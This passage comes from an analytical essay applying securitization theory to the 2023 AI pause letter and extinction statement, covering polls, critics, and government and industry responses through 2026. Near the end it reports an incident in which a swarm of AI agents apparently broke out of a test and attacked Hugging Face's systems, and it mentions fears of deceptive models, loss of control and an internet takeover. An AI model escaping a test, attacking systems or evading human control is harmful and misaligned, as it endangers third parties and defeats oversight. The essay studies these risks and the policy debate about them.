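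### What Americans told pollsters in 2023

On 3 April, five days after the letter became public, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults whether they would support a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". It first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had asked for the pause, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". Of the respondents, 69% were in favour, 13% were against and the rest did not take a side. The wording favoured a yes, because it mentioned supporters of the pause but no opponents, and "some kinds" let respondents imagine a pause on whatever AI they disliked.

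Later that month Rethink Priorities, a non-profit research group, tried a more neutral version on 2,444 adults. The group told them only that "some" technology leaders had signed, and briefly explained why others disagreed. Support fell to 51%, with 25% against, 20% neutral and 4% who didn't know. Rethink Priorities thought its wording might explain the lower figure, but that may be only part of the reason. YouGov had also tried several wordings, including one with a statement of opposition, and support stayed between 58% and 61% in all of them. Rethink Priorities also offered a neutral answer, and it recruited respondents through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, then adjusted the results to match the US population.

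Making the pause compulsory doesn't seem to have put many people off. In a review of American polls from September 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, lists one in which 49% supported "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" and 25% opposed it. The AI Policy Institute, which ran that poll with YouGov, campaigns for caution about AI. AI Impacts warned that Rethink Priorities might have an agenda too.

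Rethink Priorities showed 2,407 adults the text of the extinction statement on 2 and 3 June, starting three days after its release. It estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When it asked about support instead of agreement, 58% supported it and 22% opposed it. People aged 18 to 24 were the most sceptical, though a majority of them agreed.

The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans* (2023) describes the claim that respondents accepted both as a risk to "the future of humanity" and as a threat to civilisation, which are not the same thing. The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future* reports that 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure, and that 70% of Donald Trump's 2020 voters saw a threat,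 compared with 60% of Joe Biden's. Reuters published the poll on 17 May, almost two weeks before the extinction statement, so the statement could not have influenced the responses.

| What pollsters asked US adults in 2023 | Pollster | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause, with more than 1,000 technology leaders in favour | YouGov, April | 69% | 13% |
| Pause, with technology leaders on both sides | Rethink Priorities, April | 51% | 25% |
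| Legally enforced pause | AI Policy Institute and YouGov, in AI Impacts | 49% | 25% |
| Whether AI threatens humanity's future | Reuters/Ipsos, in The Hill, May | 61% | 22% |
| Agreement with the extinction statement | Rethink Priorities, June | 59% | 26% |

### Agreement without much worry

Agreement with the extinction statement meets only half of the Copenhagen School's milder test for acceptance, because the Center proposed no extraordinary measures for an audience to support. People can agree that reducing a risk should be "a global priority" without giving anything up or saying which other priority should rank lower. Rethink Priorities warned that agreement might not lead to support for specific policies. It added that people might also support a policy without thinking AI is as serious a risk as nuclear war.

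Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. In June it estimated that 68% of adults worried "only a little bit" or less, down about three points from April. The statement and the publicity around it had therefore changed very little. The chance that a randomly chosen American in June was more worried than one in April was just 52%. But the statement had had only three days to spread, and many respondents may not have heard of it before the survey.

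In April, a Rethink Priorities survey asked people to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 42%, followed by climate change. AI came last with 4%, below a pandemic (8%) and asteroid impact. The public thus ranked AI below both pandemics and nuclear war, the risks the Center would soon place it alongside. Because respondents could choose only one cause, the result gives little indication of how many people thought AI a serious danger but not the greatest one.

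The people who rejected the extinction statement gave similar reasons. Rethink Priorities sorted their explanations by theme in a follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, and the most common was that other problems were a higher priority. Only 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and some of those thought AI was dangerous in other ways. 8.8% said AI would stay under human control. Many respondents thought AI might become a threat later but wasn't one yet. They were disputing urgency, the part of a securitizing move that the Center for AI Safety had barely asserted.

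Answers about the probability of extinction depended heavily on how the question was asked. In April, when Rethink Priorities offered verbal choices, only 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. In June it asked for a percentage chance by 2100, and half the population gave 15% or more. The average was 26%, although the most common answer was about 1%. People who really expected a 15% chance of extinction by 2100 would presumably worry more than a little. Rethink Priorities doubted that respondents understood what their numbers implied, and it had already suggested that such surveys might collect "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot.

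Support for regulation was firmer and, as with the British lockdown, much of it predated the warnings. In November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, a poll by Harris and MITRE found that 82% of Americans would support government regulation of AI. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked about a federal agency for AI like the one that approves medicines, and 55% were in favour. In April, Rethink Priorities found 70% support for much the same proposal. The pause letter may explain some of the rise, but the two polls recruited people differently and disagreed widely on other questions. Monmouth found that 9% of adults expected AI to do more good than harm, while Rethink Priorities found 48% three months later.

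### Opinion by late 2026

Most Americans now say AI is moving too fast. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63%, while 19% were content with the pace and 2% wanted it faster. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 adults in late September, found that 64% thought development was too fast and 8% thought it was too slow. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say it was too fast, by 76% to 54%.

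The gap between the parties is probably recent. In 2023, Rethink Priorities found no difference by party in support for a pause. In early summer 2026, YouGov (2026) reported that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Between that poll and AP-NORC's, President Trump publicly resisted calls for a slowdown, which may have changed some Republicans' views. But two pollsters asking different questions can also differ by ten points without any change in opinion.

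About eight in ten adults, including large majorities of both parties, told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Future of Life Institute had feared a similar loss of control in 2023. About as many adults said the same about protecting American workers. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, spoke to Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver. He mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill nearly everybody, but he worried most that self-driving lorries would take his job.

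General unease about AI is no higher than in 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2026, up two points from a year before but the same as in August 2023. None of these pollsters asked about emergency powers. People who answer "too fast" may want a six-month pause, a stricter regulator or just fewer customer service chatbots. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, which suggests that many people who want the government to act have little faith in the politicians who would do it.

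### The researchers whom the letter cited

The Future of Life Institute opened the pause letter by saying that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". The first research cited in its footnotes was the 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, which is usually called "Stochastic Parrots". The name compares such a model to a parrot because it strings together likely words without understanding them.

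Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, publicly rejected the letter on 31 March (Gebru, Bender et al., 2023). They agreed with some of the Institute's recommendations, including watermarks to distinguish real media from synthetic, which they had proposed themselves, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They argued that AI was already causing harm, with companies exploiting workers and taking other people's data on a huge scale, synthetic media spreading prejudice and polluting public information, and a few people accumulating power.

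Gebru and colleagues thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" was itself harmful, because it encourages people to trust what a chatbot produces and makes the machine seem responsible for harm when the company that built it is responsible. They rejected the Future of Life Institute's description of an out-of-control race, arguing that companies were making decisions for profit and that governments could regulate those decisions. In their view, calling for a pause accepted the companies' picture of the future and disputed only when it should arrive.

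They called for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and holding them liable for what their products do. They agreed with the Institute that unelected tech leaders should not make the decisions, but they did not want academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley to make them either. They wanted to hear from people such as migrants who face automated border controls, artists whose work companies had used without permission, and workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering chatbots' output.

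In securitization terms, Gebru and colleagues rejected the existential threat and replaced the referent object, but kept the urgency, writing that it was "indeed time to act". They called for ordinary legislation, most of it compatible with the audits and liability rules in the pause letter.

Some critics went too far in claiming that the Future of Life Institute had addressed none of the harms already under way. The pause letter includes warnings about propaganda and the automation of jobs, and a call for liability rules. When Fox Business asked the Institute about the criticism for *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the Institute pointed to its FAQs, where it acknowledges discrimination, misinformation, the concentration of economic power and environmental damage.

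The Institute's defence of its footnote was weaker. Its president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that citing people "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the letter as a whole. But the sentence refers to "human-competitive intelligence", a phrase Gebru and colleagues listed among the things they considered imaginary, so they did not endorse even that sentence.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whom the Institute also cited, had a different complaint. She accepted that AI could contribute to human extinction, but said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make such dangers worse, because existing systems could influence decisions about nuclear war and climate change. On her account, people worried about existential risk have as much reason to examine current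 AI products as future ones. Dan Hendrycks, another researcher the Institute cited, stood by the letter and said it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

Much of the press coverage was about the letter's backers rather than its proposals. Reuters named Elon Musk in its headline and later corrected the story, which had called his foundation the Institute's primary donor rather than a major one. Tegmark had to explain that Musk took no part in drafting the letter. Popular Science focused on the longtermist beliefs of the letter's supporters. Gebru and colleagues were dismayed at how favourable the coverage had been. Readers of these stories would have learned more about the backers' motives than about what an audit of an AI lab might involve.

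### "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday"

The extinction statement drew a more general objection, that extinction was the wrong thing to discuss. On 31 May, the day after its release, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay on the website of the AI research group fast.ai, compared the danger from AI with the others the Center had named. It argued that the world was still in a pandemic, that Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and that climate change, which the Center left out, had very likely begun. If the signatories believed that current AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everybody, the essay argued, the industry's leaders should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments.

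This is a good argument against anyone who claims there is an emergency. It has less force against people who asked only for AI risk to be a priority, because governments spend money on many dangers they do not expect this year. The signatories' conduct fits the belief that AI was a risk to manage rather than an imminent threat, and the Center's statement does not commit them to believing the threat was imminent.

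In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and answers with a basic principle of risk management: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A dam engineer, for example, plans for rare floods even when there are smaller problems to fix today. The principle justifies some attention to extinction risk but doesn't settle how much, and the *Nature* editors could fairly answer that AI's present harms still need to be addressed.

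The *Washington Post* was similarly dismissive a week later. According to the same 2024 article, the newspaper called extinction from AI "a purely hypothetical risk" that came from thought experiments on the fringes of tech culture, and quoted critics who thought the belief was closer to religion than research.

The bluntest rejection came from the British Computer Society (BCS), the professional body for computing. On 7 June it began collecting signatures for a counter-letter, and more than 1,370 people signed, including Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Anne-Marie Imafidon, who runs Stemettes. The letter begins by stating that "AI is not an existential threat to humanity" and predicts that AI will be "a transformative force for good" if people make the right choices about how to build and use it.

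BCS gave no argument for the denial, and the condition that follows it leaves open what AI will be if people choose badly. It made a more substantial case against a pause, arguing that some countries and organisations would ignore it and bad actors would gain an advantage. It wanted professional standards, licensed practitioners, and regulation of how people use AI instead of the technology itself. The signatories hoped that "Coded in Britain" would become a worldwide mark of quality. BCS was therefore promoting one country's industry, whereas the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety had spoken for humanity.

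### Critics who share the fear

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the Institute had asked for too little, while Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer whose newsletter follows AI closely, has come to think it asked for too much. In 2023 Mowshowitz considered the pause letter deeply flawed and declined to sign it, but was happy that it existed. He took this back in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (Mowshowitz, 2025), writing, "This was a mistake. I was wrong."

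Mowshowitz gave two reasons. The letter had weakened the extinction statement, which he thought much better and had signed. Opponents had also used the letter for years as "a club with which to browbeat or mock" anybody who warned about advanced AI. They could claim that such a person must have wanted a pause in 2023 or must want one now, which he said was usually untrue.

In Wæver's theory, a speaker who raises a false alarm loses authority. Mowshowitz described a less direct effect, in which the Future of Life Institute made the demand and other people suffered the consequences. His evidence is his own experience of the debate, and the polls neither support nor refute his claim. A majority of Americans agreed with the extinction statement two months after the pause letter appeared, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed it. But Mowshowitz was writing about arguments among people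 who follow AI policy, and a national survey would include few of them. Without the letter, the same mockery might have been aimed at some other text.

Mowshowitz did sign the Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, because he thought its demand was narrow. Its loudest opponents mostly believe that nobody will build superintelligence in the next few years. If they are right, he argued, any reasonable version of the prohibition would barely affect AI development in that time. He cited the Institute's polling, in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. The Institute was polling on its own proposal, so these figures deserve some caution.

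Other critics within AI safety objected to pausing on technical grounds. They argued that safety researchers learn from working with powerful models, that their mostly theoretical work before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 had achieved little, and that a halt in training would leave them studying increasingly outdated systems. This argument supports continued access to strong models more than an unlimited race to build them, since researchers had hardly finished studying GPT-4 after six months.

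### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

The *Nature* editors and Gebru and colleagues both claimed that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that are already occurring. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Two included only Americans, and the one in May split its participants evenly between the United States and Britain.

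They randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, either about AI as a catastrophic danger, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments also how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

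The headlines about catastrophe led people to rate AI as more capable of causing one, by a modest 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. They did not reduce concern about immediate harms, and in February they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points. Participants in the June experiment thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely, regardless of what they had read.

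One result did support the critics. In May, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so they corrected for the likelihood that a few would look significant by luck. After the correction, the probability of seeing such a drop by chance was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The drop did not reappear when they repeated the test in June with 4,800 people. They concluded that they had found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a more careful claim than the one in their title.

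The design has limits too. The participants came from Prolific, and the researchers balanced them by ideology and gender but did not draw a representative sample. The participants had also lived through a year of headlines about AI doom before the experiments began, so Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of five more headlines rather than the year of coverage that critics were complaining about. Participants could also rate several dangers equally highly, so the ratings do not capture how dangers compete for limited attention. The researchers asked some participants to rank the dangers, which would have forced a choice, but the main text of the article gives no results for the rankings.

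The experiment in May also asked about support for AI governance and policies, but the main text doesn't report those answers either. The omission is unfortunate because they bear most directly on securitization: an audience may come to think AI more dangerous without supporting drastic measures. Rethink Priorities had found in April 2023 that people who thought extinction within fifty years more likely were also more likely to support a pause, but the link with support for a federal regulator was unreliable. This was a correlation in a single survey, and people who already disliked AI may have been inclined both to think extinction more likely and to support a pause.

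The public can worry about two things at once more easily than a parliament can legislate on both. A committee that spends a morning on extinction cannot spend it on hiring discrimination, and a foundation can give each dollar only once. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments cannot show how the warnings affect committee time or grant money. Finding out would require following hearings, bills and grants over several years and estimating what legislators and funders would have done without the warnings.

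*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called fears about human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. The committee still thought catastrophe could not be ruled out. The paper itself objects to treating extinction as the most important risk, a framing it links to wealthy parties in the global North. It argues that the immediate effects of disinformation would matter far more in poorer countries, and gives the example of Kenya, which had suffered misinformation campaigns before today's chatbots existed.

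Some of the measures would help with both kinds of harm. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that people should discuss the doomsday risks and the present harms together. A law that makes developers liable for their products covers a biased hiring tool as well as a dangerous future system, which is one reason the Center for AI Safety could endorse a liability proposal from critics of the industry. Only measures that address one kind of harm force a choice between the two. For example, a cap on the computing power used for training does not help an artist whose work a company has already taken.

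## How governments and AI companies responded

To act on the two 2023 texts, governments and companies would have to pass laws, spend money or stop work on profitable products, so their responses are a harder test than opinion polls.

### What would count as success

Under the Copenhagen School's strictest test, a securitization succeeds only if somebody takes emergency action outside the ordinary rules. In a 2016 article, Rita Floyd proposed a simpler test. A relevant agent must change its behavior after someone warns of a threat, and whoever gave the warning must justify the change by citing that threat.

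Floyd defines a relevant agent as the speaker or somebody acting on the speaker's instructions. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety could not instruct anybody who builds or regulates AI, so on a literal reading neither could have succeeded. A fairer question is whether somebody with power adopted their claim and acted on it. A prime minister who quotes the extinction statement in a speech also becomes a securitizing actor, and Floyd's test then applies to the prime minister.

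There are therefore three responses to look for. Officials and executives may repeat the claim that AI threatens humanity's survival, change their behaviour and give that threat as the reason, or take extraordinary measures. Extraordinary measures would satisfy even the strictest test. Repeating the claim is easy, and many people in power did it.

### Britain

On 29 March 2023, the day the pause letter became public, the British government published a white paper that proposed no new AI law or regulator. The government's tone then changed considerably, and seven months later it hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park.

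On 24 May, Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei in Downing Street, and their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Six days later, the Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement, which all three executives had signed. Sunak shared it on Twitter and wrote, "The government is looking very carefully at this."

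In a speech on 26 October, Sunak quoted the extinction statement in full. He then said that the risk was not something to be "losing sleep over right now", that some experts thought it would never happen, and that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". A securitizing actor normally wants an audience to feel that ordinary politics is too slow. Sunak gave the claim the authority of his office but rejected that conclusion.

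In 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak shifted the British government's work on AI toward safety. In April ministers had announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, largely to build Britain's own capability in the technology and encourage its use. In June Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed the pause letter, to chair it. Under Hogarth, the taskforce recruited researchers to test models for dangerous capabilities, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute.

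At the Bletchley summit on 1 and 2 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. It acknowledges the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. The word "unintentional" matters because it covers dangers that no enemy has planned. "Catastrophic" is weaker than "extinction", and diplomats could accept it whether they had in mind an engineered virus, a cyberattack or a loss of control.

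The declaration committed its signatories only to keep talking and study the risks together. The host government also asked Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on the science. Britain meets Floyd's test better than any other government, since Sunak cited the threat to explain the summit and the new institute, although both were ordinary acts of government paid for from the regular budget.

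### The European Union

A dozen members of the European Parliament answered the pause letter in April 2023. They were working on the AI Act, a law the European Commission had proposed two years earlier. They distanced themselves from the letter's more alarmist statements but agreed that powerful AI needed serious political attention. They promised rules tailored to foundation models and asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and President Biden to convene a world summit. They ignored the request for a pause and treated the alarm as support for a bill they were already negotiating.

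Von der Leyen adopted the extinction statement's warning of a "risk of extinction from AI" in her speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in their review of 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI. In the same speech, she offered AI start-ups the use of Europe's public supercomputers to train their models. The offer did not contradict the warning, because those training runs would be far smaller than the ones the Future of Life Institute wanted to stop, but she evidently did not think the danger called for less AI.

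The AI Act contains what remains of the alarm in European law. It places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2025, these developers have had to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect their models from theft, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The Act's preamble mentions problems of human control and models that copy themselves.

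The legislators defined systemic risk broadly, as a large effect on the EU market arising from a model's reach or from harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition covers extinction along with many other risks. France, Germany and Italy resisted even these rules, arguing in November 2023, two months after von der Leyen's speech, that developers of foundation models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Their position suggests that they did not believe they faced an emergency.

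Bareis and colleagues also note that the Commission appointed Bengio to chair one of the groups drafting the code of practice for these rules. The final code of July 2025 lists four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Assessing loss of control, which the Institute had described as a threat to civilization, thus became one part of complying with the code.

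### The United States

Asked about the extinction statement, White House press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre said that to seize AI's opportunities "we must first mitigate its risks". Like the Center for AI Safety, she spoke of mitigating risks, but she did not mention extinction.

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They promised to test models internally and externally before release, share information about risks, guard the models against theft and develop ways to label AI-made content. The commitments on particular models covered only those more powerful than the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, a threshold close to the one in the pause letter. The Institute had wanted companies to pause at that threshold, while the administration asked them to test the models they built beyond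 it.

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 went further, requiring companies to tell the government when they used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, share the results of their safety tests and report large computing clusters. These requirements came close to the "oversight and tracking" the Institute had requested.

The order was also the closest any government came to an extraordinary measure. Biden based the reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War so that presidents could direct industry for national defence. But he used only its power to demand information, which earlier administrations had used to survey industry. The order's opening justifies it with a list of harms that includes fraud, discrimination, disinformation, displaced workers and risks to national security. The list does not include extinction,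 so the order does not meet Floyd's requirement that the speaker justify the action by the threat in the original warning. This fits Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's finding that the order's language is mostly risk-based.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and his administration published its AI plan in July. *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, summarises the plan as encouraging innovation by removing regulations, though the plan also supports evaluations of AI systems and biosecurity measures. A threat to human survival would not disappear with a change of president, so the removal of the measures against it suggests that it had never become a settled matter of security in Washington.

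Bareis and colleagues argue that Elon Musk's closeness to Trump, and that of the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen to Vice President JD Vance, helped to bring existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. That claim is hard to reconcile with the actions of the administration, which began by abolishing the one federal rule that required developers to report their largest training runs.

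### The United Nations and China

United Nations officials repeated the claims more readily than most national leaders did. On 12 June 2023 the secretary-general, António Guterres, said that scientists had declared AI an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war" and that the world must take their warnings seriously. He also warned against overlooking the damage digital technology was already doing, and expressed interest in an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The UN has since created an advisory body and a scientific panel, which can inform governments but have no power to inspect laboratories.

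UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, responded to the pause letter within days by urging governments to apply its global recommendation on AI ethics. The Future of Life Institute presented this as evidence that its letter was already channelling political will, and wrote that UNESCO had "leveraged" the letter. The word fits, because UNESCO's member states had adopted the recommendation in 2021 and the agency used the letter as an occasion to demand that they carry it out.

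China's government did not publicly adopt either text. In April 2023, two weeks after the pause letter, it published draft rules on generative AI, which took effect in August. They made providers responsible for what their systems produce and required security assessments for services that could influence public opinion. The government had already regulated recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, so the draft continued earlier policy. China did agree in principle that AI should remain under human control, signing the Bletchley Declaration and calling for such control in its own Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023.

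### No laboratory paused

No AI laboratory stopped training because of the pause letter. At an event in April 2023, Altman said that an earlier version of the letter had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5, and added, "We are not and won't for some time." OpenAI may therefore have met the letter's terms for a while for its own reasons. But competitors had no promise to rely on, so the delay could not relieve the pressure on them. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its intended rival to GPT-4, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

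Other people in the industry dismissed the proposed pause. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told Reuters that asking one particular group to pause would not solve the challenges, though he signed the extinction statement two months later. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, called the letter virtue signalling. If he meant that it would not stop a training run, events over the next six months supported him. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

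A year later, the Institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, acknowledged that companies had instead put "vast investments in infrastructure to train ever-more giant AI systems". By 2026 the sums were much larger. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The claim that had made headlines around the world in 2023 now appeared among the investment risks in a stock market filing.

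Some companies accepted a weaker version of the pause. In September 2023, as the six months the Institute had asked for ran out, Anthropic published a policy that committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit they had set in advance. A conditional pause is easier to promise because the company decides when the condition applies. It is also easier to withdraw. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Anthropic has removed its pledge to halt development if it fails to control the risks.

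### The warnings of September 2026

Three years later, on 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) quotes his accusation that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everybody by the end of the decade.

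Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, observes that this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

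Some people who took the danger seriously did not use the language of emergency. The security experts in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) argued that incidents already on record justified tighter oversight but not panic. They and Coxon were looking at the same companies, but disagreed about whether to treat what they saw as a threat or as a risk to manage.

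On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, so its development could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was an incident that OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

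Amodei could point to an attack that had happened, whereas the Future of Life Institute had in 2023 described a danger from systems that did not exist. He also estimated a time frame and proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (ABC News, 2026) explains that the limits might require government waivers from antitrust law. Such waivers are the part of the plan closest to an extraordinary measure, since they would suspend an ordinary rule because of the threat, though a government would still be granting them through legal channels.

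Amodei insisted that pacing did not mean halting, and wrote that the idea of a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anybody effectively. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that the extra time would have been wasted, whereas researchers could learn a lot from current models.

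This is a good argument about laboratory research, but it is weaker against the rest of the pause letter, because the Institute also wanted to use the time for shared safety rules, outside audits and regulators. Work on those could have begun without a deceptive model to study. Amodei's own plan starts with outside evaluators, and he values extra time for public deliberation. Companies that had begun outside evaluation and public deliberation in 2023 would have had three years' practice.

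Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted Amodei's point that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. But Karpf observed that Anthropic was winning that race, preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

The White House answered by asking it to do exactly that. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

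- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole system and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The third layer resembles the outside audits the Institute had asked for in 2023. The accord created no new legal duties but left open the possibility of a later law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. They did not include slowing down. On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched a large range of products. Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market debut until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the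 company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Amodei signed the accord and told reporters it was only "a start".

In November, Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he reported that evaluators had begun working inside Anthropic and welcomed a new hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents. He proposed a law requiring five things: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first and because he thought companies could build it safely. The head of a leading laboratory had come to share much of the Institute's view of the danger, but he rejected the pause it had called for. According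 to The Straits Times, some legislative efforts aimed to suspend AI progress until federal oversight existed, but Congress had passed no such measure by the time Amodei wrote.

### Which responses the texts caused

Sunak, von der Leyen and Guterres all cited the extinction statement or its signatories' warning, and the European parliamentarians wrote their April letter in reply to the pause letter. This is the best evidence of direct influence. It shows that politicians found the texts useful in explaining their policies, but it is harder to establish that the texts changed those policies.

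Much of the government activity on AI was already under way. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and EU member states had added provisions on general-purpose AI by December 2022. Britain had planned its taskforce before either text appeared. In the United States, the government's standards agency had published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023, and Biden and Harris had met AI executives before the extinction statement appeared. China's new rules extended earlier ones.

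ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for much of the rest. Its release in November 2022 alarmed legislators, and alarm at GPT-4 led the Institute to write its letter. If the same event prompted both the letter and the governments' action, governments would have acted after the texts appeared even if no official had read them. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had also grown more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI.

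The texts probably had the most influence on which dangers got attention. The Bletchley summit concentrated on the most capable models and catastrophic harm, the subject both texts had drawn attention to. A summit prompted only by ChatGPT might well have concentrated on jobs, copyright and disinformation. Britain announced the Bletchley summit on 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement. The timing suggests some influence, though the European parliamentarians had already asked for a summit and Sunak had already discussed existential threats with the three executives.

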